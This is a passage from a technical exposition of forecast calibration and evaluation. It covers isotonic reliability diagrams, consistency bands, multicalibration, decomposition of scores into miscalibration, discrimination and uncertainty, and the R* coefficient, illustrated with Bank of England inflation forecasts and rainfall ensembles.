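T-calibration as defined above is conditional, because it must hold within every group. Unconditional T-calibration requires only that the errors balance over all cases together. In simple settings this means

E[V(T(F), Y)] = 0.

For the mean, unconditional T-calibration requires forecasts to be unbiased, meaning that the average forecast equals the average outcome. For a quantile, it is the unconditional quantile calibration of the previous section, at a single level. Conditional T-calibration implies the unconditional form, but the converse is false.

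The unfocused forecaster, for instance, is unbiased. But when the stated mean is 1.5, the outcomes average only about 1.18, because about 82% of them come from the curve centred at 1 and the rest from the curve centred at 2. When the stated mean is −1.5, the outcomes average about −1.18, so the two errors cancel overall.

For means and quantiles, the two forms are equivalent if the residual Y − X is independent of the forecast X. The residuals then have the same distribution in every group, so if they balance overall, they also balance within each group.

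### Drawing the diagram

The T-reliability diagram plots the actual T of the outcomes against the stated value x. If the forecast is T-calibrated, the curve lies on the diagonal. Where the curve is above the diagonal, the stated values are too low. For the unfocused forecaster's mean, the curve is

x − ½ tanh(x/2).

It crosses the diagonal at zero. Far from zero it runs almost parallel to the diagonal, half a unit closer to the horizontal axis, so this forecaster's large predictions are too extreme.

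To draw the curve from data, we need the outcomes for each stated value, but most values occur only once. For binary events, the traditional solution was to sort the forecast probabilities into bins and plot the observed frequency in each. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, showed that this method is unstable. For one set of rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger, diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins looked very different. With 10 bins, the curve had a sharp spike near a forecast probability of 25%.

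Their solution was to replace the bins with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes it as follows:

1. Sort the cases by forecast. Make each case its own group, and use its outcome as the group's value.
2. If a group has a higher value than the next group, merge the two. The new value is T of all the outcomes in the merged group.
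3. Repeat step 2 until the values never fall.

Suppose a forecaster predicts means of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the outcomes are 2, 1, 3 and 6. The first two outcomes are in the wrong order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 1.5. The values are now 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 6, which never fall, so the algorithm stops.

| Forecast | Outcome | Recalibrated value | Position relative to the diagonal |
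|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | above |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | below |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | on it |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | above |

The diagram joins the points (1, 1.5), (2, 1.5), (3, 3) and (4, 6) with straight lines. If the forecasts were lower medians instead, the first group's value would be the lower median of 1 and 2, and the recalibrated values would be 1, 1, 3 and 6. In both versions the last value comes from a single outcome, so four cases are far too few for a real assessment.

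Dimitriadis and colleagues named their approach CORP, for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm. Consistent means that the estimated curve converges to the true one as the record grows, provided the true curve never falls. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases if the forecaster uses a few fixed probabilities, but only to the cube root if the probabilities vary continuously. The approach is reproducible because the analyst has no settings to choose.

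No other choice of bins gives better recalibrated forecasts, as long as the recalibrated values never fall as the original forecasts rise. The bins appear in the diagram as horizontal segments. At Niamey, one set of forecasts came from the 52-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs its weather model 52 times and uses the share of runs with rain as the probability. The algorithm put forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52 in one bin, where it rained 12.5% of the time, and those from 21/52 to 42/52 in another, where it rained 48.1% of the time.

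In 2023, Gneiting and Resin extended CORP from binary events to real-valued outcomes and to any single-valued T with an identification function. If T is an interval, as a median can be, they use its lower or upper end. They changed step 2 of the algorithm, replacing the observed frequency with T. They relied on work by Alexander Jordan, Anja Mühlemann and Johanna Ziegel, who showed in 2022 that the resulting values remain optimal for a broad class of consistent scoring functions, which are penalties whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true T. For published forecasts of butterfly populations, the diagrams showed that both a ridge regression and a simple null model were reliable, although the regression was much better at telling large populations from small ones.

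### If the true curve falls

CORP assumes that the true recalibration curve never falls, meaning that higher forecasts go with outcomes at least as high. Dimitriadis and colleagues defend this assumption as natural because practitioners routinely dismiss falling curves as artefacts. It also stabilises the estimate and prevents spikes like the one at Niamey. Gneiting and Resin add that if the assumption fails, the diagram shows a horizontal segment, which still indicates a lack of reliability.

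This last argument is sound for detection. A horizontal segment can meet the diagonal at only one point, so a true curve that falls over some range will look miscalibrated in a large enough sample. But in a small sample, as the four-case example suggests, even calibrated forecasts produce horizontal segments, so a flat stretch alone is weak evidence of miscalibration.

The assumption can also hide what is wrong with a forecast. The sign-reversed forecaster states a mean of −μ when the true mean is μ, so the true curve is a straight line with slope −1. Isotonic regression would turn it into a nearly flat line around zero. A forecaster who picked numbers at random would get the same diagram, although the sign-reversed forecasts become perfect mean forecasts once we flip their sign. A plain scatter plot is also worth checking if forecasts might be systematically reversed.

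### How far from the diagonal is too far?

Because the record is finite, the curve will not lie exactly on the diagonal even if the forecast is calibrated. A consistency band shows how far from the diagonal chance alone is likely to move the curve. To construct the band, the analyst keeps the forecasts, simulates new outcomes as if the forecasts were calibrated, and runs the algorithm on them. After many repetitions, a 90% band contains the middle 90% of the simulated curves at each forecast value. Because the band applies to each value separately, the probability that a calibrated forecast's curve leaves it somewhere can exceed 10%. Dimitriadis and colleagues also offer confidence bands, which surround the estimated curve instead of the diagonal and show where the true curve is likely to be.

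If the forecaster issues full distributions, the obvious way to simulate outcomes is to draw each one from its forecast F, which assumes auto-calibration. This works for threshold probabilities, because T-calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent for a binary event, but it can mislead for other features. Suppose the true distribution is N(μ, 1) but the forecaster states N(μ, σ²) with σ = 0.5. The stated mean is correct, but the simulated outcomes scatter only half as much around μ as the real ones. The band is therefore too narrow, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the mean is miscalibrated. With σ above 1, the band would be too wide and could hide a real error in the mean.

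Gneiting and Resin therefore propose a second method, which resamples residuals and also works for forecasts that are single numbers. In the four-case example, the residuals (outcome minus forecast) are 1, −1, 0 and 2. Their average is 0.5, which is the forecaster's overall bias. Subtracting it leaves 0.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 1.5. The analyst simulates an outcome for any forecast by adding one of these four numbers, chosen at random.

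This method requires the residuals to be independent of the forecasts, which is often unrealistic. For example, errors in river-level forecasts may be larger when the forecast level is high. The band would then be too narrow at high levels, and a calibrated forecast could fall outside it. If the residuals were independent of the forecasts, conditional and unconditional calibration would be equivalent, and for the mean it would be enough to check for overall bias. The diagram is therefore most useful when the residuals may depend on the forecasts, but that is also when the band is least reliable. Gneiting and Resin call the method crude and encourage others to develop bands for specific features.

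Both methods also treat the cases as exchangeable, although consecutive days of weather or quarters of inflation usually depend on one another.

### Multicalibration for distributional properties

Computer scientists developed much the same theory while trying to train predictors that are calibrated within many subgroups of a population. They asked for which features, or properties, this is possible. Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, call a property sensible for calibration if a predictor that always states its true value, given a person's characteristics, is T-calibrated in every population. They credit Jung and colleagues with a simple example in which the variance fails this condition. Half the population always has outcome 0 and the other half always has outcome 1. The true variance is 0 for each person, so the predictor states 0 for everyone, but the outcomes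 across the whole population have variance 0.25.

Noarov and Roth prove that, under mild conditions, a continuous property is sensible for calibration exactly when it is elicitable, meaning that some scoring function has its lowest expected value only at the property's true value. Under these conditions, a property is elicitable exactly when it has an identification function. Gneiting and Resin had shown that having an identification function is sufficient for a property to be sensible for calibration, and Noarov and Roth show that it is also necessary. It is necessary because, without an identification function, there are two distributions with the same value of the property whose mixture has a different value. A population that combines the two in the right proportions is then a counterexample.

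Noarov and Roth also show how to work around this limit. We can calibrate the variance jointly with the mean by grouping people who have the same stated mean and the same stated variance. We can likewise calibrate expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a given quantile, jointly with that quantile. This is useful for banks, which use expected shortfall to measure risk.

According to Resin and colleagues, the two theories developed independently and at the same time, and they overlap substantially. Without the subgroups, multicalibration reduces to T-calibration, which follows Dawid's principle. The 2026 paper also extends the theory to features that can take several values at once, such as the most likely class when there are ties. Modal calibration, from the previous section, is therefore also a form of T-calibration.

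### A stronger requirement for each group

Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, propose a related notion, distribution calibration with respect to T. It groups cases by T(F), as before, but requires the average forecast in each group to match the whole distribution of outcomes:

Q(Y ≤ y | T(F)) = E[F(y) | T(F)] for every y.

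This is marginal calibration within each group. Resin and colleagues point out that it covers a range of notions. If T is constant, there is only one group and we get ordinary marginal calibration. If T is the forecast itself, we get auto-calibration.

The forecast N(μ, 0.25), issued when the truth is N(μ, 1), is T-calibrated for the mean but not distribution calibrated with respect to it, because the outcomes in each group are more spread out than the forecasts. Distribution calibration implies T-calibration if mixing distributions with the same value of T preserves that value. Without this condition the implication can fail, as it does for the variance. The perfect forecast is distribution calibrated with respect to the variance, since the average of all the N(μ, 1) curves is N(0, 2), which is also the distribution of the outcomes. But it is not T-calibrated for the variance, because the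 outcomes have variance 2 and every forecast has variance 1.

Derr and colleagues illustrate the two notions with a system that Wisconsin's public schools use to predict whether students will graduate on time. Officials convert each predicted probability into a low, medium or high risk of dropping out. The average prediction in the categories does not match the actual graduation rate, so the system is not distribution calibrated with respect to them. Derr and colleagues still consider the categories calibrated, because students in the high-risk category graduate less often than the others. This seems too generous, because T-calibration requires the graduation rate in each category to fall within the range that defines it. The rates could be in the right order even if all three fell within the low-risk range.

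If the predicted probabilities were calibrated, the categories would be too. More generally, T-calibration carries over to any feature T′ that is a function of T, provided that mixing distributions with the same value of T′ preserves that value. Derr and colleagues state this condition correctly for forecasts with finitely many values. Resin and colleagues' more general version places the condition on T instead, which is not enough. For example, if T is the mean and T′ is its absolute value, T satisfies the condition and the perfect forecast is T-calibrated. But if the mean is 2 on half the days when T′ is 2 and −2 on the other half, the outcomes on those days have an overall mean of 0, so the forecast is not calibrated for T′.

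## Splitting the score and computing R*

A reliability diagram shows where a forecast is miscalibrated, but it does not rank forecasters. The climatological forecaster's mean forecasts lie on the diagonal, although this forecaster uses no information about the particular day. To compare forecasters, statisticians average a penalty over many cases. They can split the average into one part for miscalibration and another for how well the forecasts distinguish high outcomes from low ones.

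### Consistent scoring functions

A scoring function S(x, y) is the penalty for stating x when the outcome is y. It is consistent for a feature T if stating the true T minimises the expected penalty. That is, for every distribution F and every x,

E[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] when Y is drawn from F.

A scoring function is strictly consistent for a functional, such as the mean, if the functional's value is the only forecast that minimizes the expected score. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, because the expected value of (x − Y)² is the variance of Y plus the squared distance between the forecast x and the mean of Y. Absolute error is consistent for the median.

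The score has to match the feature being forecast. Suppose the outcome is 0 with probability 60% and 10 with probability 40%, so the mean is 4 and the median is 0. A forecaster who correctly states the mean has an average absolute error of 4.8, while one who states 0 has an average absolute error of only 4.

### Three mean scores

The decomposition uses three mean scores, all for the same outcomes. S̄ is the score of the forecasts as issued. S̄_rc is the score of the recalibrated forecasts, which replace each stated value with the actual T of the outcomes in that group. S̄₀ is the score of the best constant forecast, the T of all outcomes together. Then

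MCB = S̄ − S̄_rc,
DSC = S̄₀ − S̄_rc,
UNC = S̄₀,

and therefore S̄ = MCB − DSC + UNC. Miscalibration (MCB) is what the forecaster loses by stating the wrong values. Discrimination (DSC) is what the recalibrated forecasts gain over a constant. Uncertainty (UNC) measures how hard the outcomes are to predict without any information, and it is the same for every forecaster.

MCB and DSC cannot be negative if S is consistent. Within a group of cases with the same stated value, the original and constant forecasts are each a single number. The recalibrated forecast is the number with the lowest expected score in that group, so neither of the others can have a lower one.

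On real data, isotonic regression recalibrates the forecasts. Among all sequences that never fall as the original forecasts rise, it finds the one with the lowest mean score. The original forecasts are one such sequence and a constant is another, so both parts are again non-negative. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) points out that the same argument covers other methods if the analyst fits the recalibration by minimising the same score and the method can produce both a constant and the unchanged forecasts. Fitting a straight line with an intercept meets these conditions for the mean.

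This kind of decomposition is much older than T-calibration. Allan Murphy published the first one in 1973 for the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability forecast for a binary event. Gneiting and Resin credit the general form to Dawid, who gave it for binary outcomes in 1986, and to later work by Ehm and Ovcharov (2017) and Pohle (2020) on point forecasts of real-valued outcomes.

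### A calculation by hand

The four-case example from the previous section had stated means of 1, 2, 3 and 4, outcomes of 2, 1, 3 and 6, and recalibrated values of 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 6. The best constant forecast is the average outcome, 3.

| Forecasts | Squared errors | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| As issued | 1, 1, 0, 4 | 1.5 |
| Recalibrated | 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.125 |
| Constant | 1, 4, 0, 9 | 3.5 |

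So MCB is 1.5 − 0.125 = 1.375, DSC is 3.5 − 0.125 = 3.375 and UNC is 3.5.

MCB splits further into an unconditional and a conditional part. The forecasts are too low by 0.5 on average, and adding 0.5 to each of them reduces the score from 1.5 to 1.25. This reduction of 0.25 is the unconditional part, which for the mean is the squared bias. The remaining 1.125 of MCB is the conditional part, which no constant shift can remove.

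With only four cases, both MCB and DSC are far too large, because isotonic regression fits three separate values to four outcomes, and two of those values reproduce an outcome exactly. The least-squares line through the four points is less flexible and gives recalibrated values of 0.9, 2.3, 3.7 and 5.1, with a mean score of 1.05. MCB then falls to 0.45 and DSC to 2.45. The difference between DSC and MCB is 2 with either method, because S̄_rc is subtracted in both and cancels.

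### The four forecasters again

The table shows the decomposition under squared error for the mean forecasts of the four forecasters from the first section. The values are exact for an unlimited record.

| Forecaster | Score | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Climatological | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unfocused | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Sign-reversed | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

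The perfect and climatological forecasters both have an MCB of 0, so only DSC distinguishes them. The sign-reversed forecaster has the same DSC as the perfect one because −μ contains the same information as μ. Gneiting and Resin often prefer the square root of MCB as a measure of calibration error, and it is in the units of the outcome. For the sign-reversed forecaster it is 2, the typical distance between the stated mean −μ and the true mean μ.

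These values assume that the recalibration may take any form. Isotonic regression would replace the sign-reversed forecasts with a constant, giving an MCB of 3 and a DSC of 0.

The components also depend on what the judge conditions on. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for machine learning and actuarial practice, distinguishes a decomposition given the forecast from one given the features used to make it. Only the first follows Dawid's principle. The earlier forecaster, who states 50% for everyone although the true rates in the two groups are 80% and 20%, has a Brier score of 0.25. Given the forecast alone, MCB and DSC are both 0. Given group membership, recalibration changes the forecasts to 80% and 20%, which reduces the score to 0.16, and MCB and DSC are both 0.09.

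### Canonical loss

Many scoring functions are consistent for the same feature. For the mean, we can build them from simple decisions. Suppose someone invests whenever the predicted return is at least η. The decision is wrong if the forecast x and the outcome y lie on opposite sides of η, and the loss is then |y − η|. This loss is a consistent score, and so is any weighted sum of these losses over different values of η.

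A canonical loss gives every η the same weight. For the mean, adding up |y − η| over all η between x and y gives (x − y)²/2, so squared error is canonical. For the α-quantile, the canonical loss is

S(x, y) = 2(1{x ≥ y} − α)(x − y),

which equals the absolute error when α is 1/2.

Other weights can lead to very different assessments. If all values are positive and each η has weight 1/η², errors at low values count more, and the score becomes y/x − log(y/x) − 1. In the four-case example, the forecasts' squared error is 57% lower than the constant's, but their new score is only 27% lower, even though both scores are consistent for the mean. A user who knows which decisions depend on the forecast should choose weights to match them. Otherwise, equal weights are a sensible default.

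Splitting MCB into an unconditional and a conditional part requires a canonical loss. Under such a loss, a forecast is unconditionally calibrated exactly when no constant shift would lower its expected score. Gneiting and Resin give an example in which this fails for another consistent score. Nine forecasts are each too low by 10/9 and the tenth, −10, is exactly right, so adding 1 to all ten removes the bias. But under a score that counts only the decision at η = −9.5, the original forecasts have a perfect score of zero, and the shift worsens it by moving the tenth forecast to the wrong side of −9.5.

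### From the components to R*

Gneiting and Resin combine the three components into one coefficient of determination:

R* = (DSC − MCB) / UNC.

Inserting the definitions gives

R* = ((S̄₀ − S̄_rc) − (S̄ − S̄_rc)) / S̄₀
= 1 − S̄/S̄₀.

R* is therefore the fraction by which the forecasts reduce the best constant forecast's score. In the four-case example it is 1 − 1.5/3.5, or 0.57. The recalibrated score cancels, so R* is the same whether the analyst recalibrates with isotonic regression, a straight line or not at all. Forecasters already used 1 − S̄/S̄₀ and called it a skill score. The new elements are its interpretation, as the difference between discrimination and miscalibration divided by uncertainty, and its extension to any feature with a suitable consistent score.

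Under squared error, R* is the R² of least-squares regression, which is 1 minus the ratio of the residual sum of squares to the total sum of squares. Under the canonical quantile loss, it is R¹, which Koenker and Machado proposed for quantile regression in 1999.

Gneiting and Resin illustrate this with a small data set from Kvålseth's 1985 article on the pitfalls of R². They fit one line by least squares and another by least absolute error (median regression). Both lines rank the cases in the same order, so isotonic regression gives them the same recalibrated values.

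| Score | DSC | UNC | DSC/UNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 10.593 | 12.000 | 0.883 |
| Absolute error | 2.333 | 2.889 | 0.808 |

The values in each row are the same for both lines, so their R² or R¹ can differ only through MCB. Least squares has the lower MCB under squared error, and median regression has the lower MCB under absolute error. The last column gives the R* of a fit with no miscalibration, which is the highest R* that any fit ranking the cases in this order can reach.

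Gneiting and Resin suggest comparing many forecasters with a scatter plot of MCB against DSC. Forecasters with the same R* lie on the same line with slope 1, and their positions along it show whether their score comes from good calibration or good discrimination.

### When R* lies between 0 and 1

A coefficient of determination should be 0 for a useless fit and 1 for a perfect one. R* always lies between 0 and 1 if the model can produce any constant and the analyst fits it by minimising the same score on the same data used to compute R*. The fitted model then scores at least as well as the best constant, so R* is not negative. It cannot exceed 1 because the score is never negative. The outcomes must also vary, since otherwise UNC is 0.

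Gneiting and Resin stress that the condition on constants is essential. Suppose the outcomes are 3, 2 and 1 at predictor values 1, 2 and 3, and the analyst fits a line through the origin. The least-squares slope is 10/14, so the line rises although the outcomes fall. Its squared errors add up to 6.86, compared with 2 for the constant forecast, so R* is 1 − 6.86/2, or about −2.43. Isotonic regression pools all three cases, so DSC is 0 and the entire difference from the constant forecast is miscalibration. With an intercept, the line would fit perfectly and R* would be 1.

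Fitting with one score and evaluating with another can cause the same problem. If the outcomes are 0, 0 and 10, the best constant under absolute error is 0, which has an R* of −0.5 under squared error.

For forecasts of new data there is no such guarantee, and R* is an ordinary skill score. Hydrologists know the squared-error version as the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. A negative value means the constant would have done better. This comparison is somewhat harsh because the constant is calculated from the outcomes, which no forecaster could have known in advance. A skill score can also use a different benchmark. For the butterfly populations in the previous section, the ridge regression had a mean squared error of 0.224 and the null model 0.262, so the regression's skill relative to the null model was about 0.15.

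### Inflation forecasts from the Bank of England

Gneiting and Resin applied the whole procedure to the Bank of England's quarterly forecasts of consumer price inflation. The Bank publishes them as fan charts, which show ranges of likely inflation that widen with the horizon. Each forecast is a two-piece normal distribution, which can have a different spread on either side of its peak. The data cover 59 quarters, from the third quarter of 2005 to the first quarter of 2020, with forecasts up to six quarters ahead.

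They began with the PIT and marginal checks. To avoid choosing bins for a histogram, they plotted the distribution function of the PIT values, which should follow the diagonal. For forecasts one quarter ahead, parts of this curve lay outside the 90% consistency band. Some correlations between PIT values in different quarters also lay outside the 90% band. These correlations should vanish beyond a short lag if the forecasts make ideal use of past inflation.

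Even uniform PIT values that are independent over time guarantee an ideal one-step forecast only if the forecaster uses no information besides past outcomes. The Bank also uses other information, such as market expectations of interest rates.

Gneiting and Resin then checked two specific features, the probability that inflation would stay at or below the Bank's 2% target and the 75% quantile. One quarter ahead, both reliability diagrams showed only minor deviations from the diagonal. At four or more quarters ahead, the results of the calibration checks looked much worse.

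Gneiting and Resin also decomposed the Brier score for the 2% threshold and the canonical quantile loss for the 75% quantile at each horizon. As the horizon grew, MCB generally increased and DSC decreased. R* declined and was negative at horizons of four quarters or more, where MCB exceeded DSC. Pohle had earlier found that the discrimination of the quantile forecasts rose noticeably at the two longest horizons. Gneiting and Resin attribute this rise to recalibration curves that decreased in places, which isotonic regression does not allow.

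They conclude that the forecasts are informative for at most three quarters ahead. A negative R* does not establish this, because the sign-reversed forecaster has an R* of −1.5 even though its forecasts contain as much information as the perfect ones. The decline in DSC is better evidence, because it shows that even recalibrated forecasts would have gained less and less over a constant forecast. A slightly negative R* could also be due to chance, since the data cover 59 quarters that depend on one another.

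### Decomposing the score of a whole distribution

The Bank of England analysis needs a separate decomposition for each feature. To assess the whole distribution at once, forecasters commonly use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The CRPS equals the Brier score integrated over all thresholds z, and also the canonical quantile loss integrated over all levels α. If the forecast puts all its probability on one value, the CRPS is the absolute error.

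The three mean scores work as before, but the analyst now has to decide what a recalibrated distribution is. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) compares several definitions, which correspond to different notions of calibration. The table shows the MCB for the second three-outcome example from the section on choosing a notion of calibration, with the outcomes coded as 1, 2 and 3, and for a set of one-day-ahead ensemble forecasts of rainfall at Frankfurt Airport.

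| How the analyst recalibrates | MCB is zero if the forecast is | Three outcomes | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among identical forecasts | auto-calibrated | 0.030 | 0.75 |
| By isotonic regression on whole distributions | isotonically calibrated | 0.015 | 0.34 |
| Separately at each quantile level | quantile calibrated | 0 | 0.18 |
| Separately at each threshold | threshold calibrated | 0 | 0.16 |

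The mean score and UNC do not depend on the method. The three-outcome example has a mean score of 0.417 and a UNC of 0.444, and Frankfurt has 0.75 and 1.21. R* is therefore the same in every row, about 0.06 for the three-outcome example and 0.38 for Frankfurt. If one method gives a larger MCB than another, its DSC is larger by the same amount.

Candille and Talagrand proposed in 2005 to recalibrate among identical forecasts, which would be ideal in theory but is useless for most real data. If every forecast is different, each recalibrated forecast puts all its probability on the outcome that occurred and scores 0, so the entire score of 0.75 at Frankfurt counts as miscalibration.

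Arnold and colleagues recommend the isotonic version. They prove that its MCB is never larger than the Candille–Talagrand value and never smaller than the threshold or quantile value. It is at least as large as the threshold value because the isotonic version imposes fewer constraints than recalibrating at each threshold. At a single threshold, the recalibrated probabilities must keep the order of the stated probabilities for any two forecasts. The isotonic version imposes an order only if one forecast is at least as high as the other at every threshold. A larger MCB can therefore mean that the method detects more miscalibration, as in the three-outcome example, but on a finite record it can also mean that the method overfits. The Frankfurt figures alone do not show how much each contributes.

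Overfitting is worst when few forecasts are comparable. Normal distributions with different standard deviations, for example, are not comparable because their cumulative distribution functions cross, though often only far out in the tails. Arnold and colleagues therefore truncate the distributions to an interval, so that crossings outside it no longer matter. They choose an interval that contains all the outcomes and changes the mean score by less than a thousandth.

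An older method by Hersbach, popular for ensemble forecasts, measures miscalibration with a check similar to the PIT histogram and gives an MCB of only 0.08 for Frankfurt. It defines DSC as what remains after the other parts are computed, so DSC can be negative, which makes it hard to interpret.

The estimated miscalibration of the Frankfurt forecasts thus ranges from 0.08 to 0.34, even without the degenerate method. An MCB value means little unless the analyst states which notion of calibration it is based on. Resin and colleagues make this point about calibration error measures in general, citing Arnold and colleagues and Resin's 2026 case study, *Calibration in context*.
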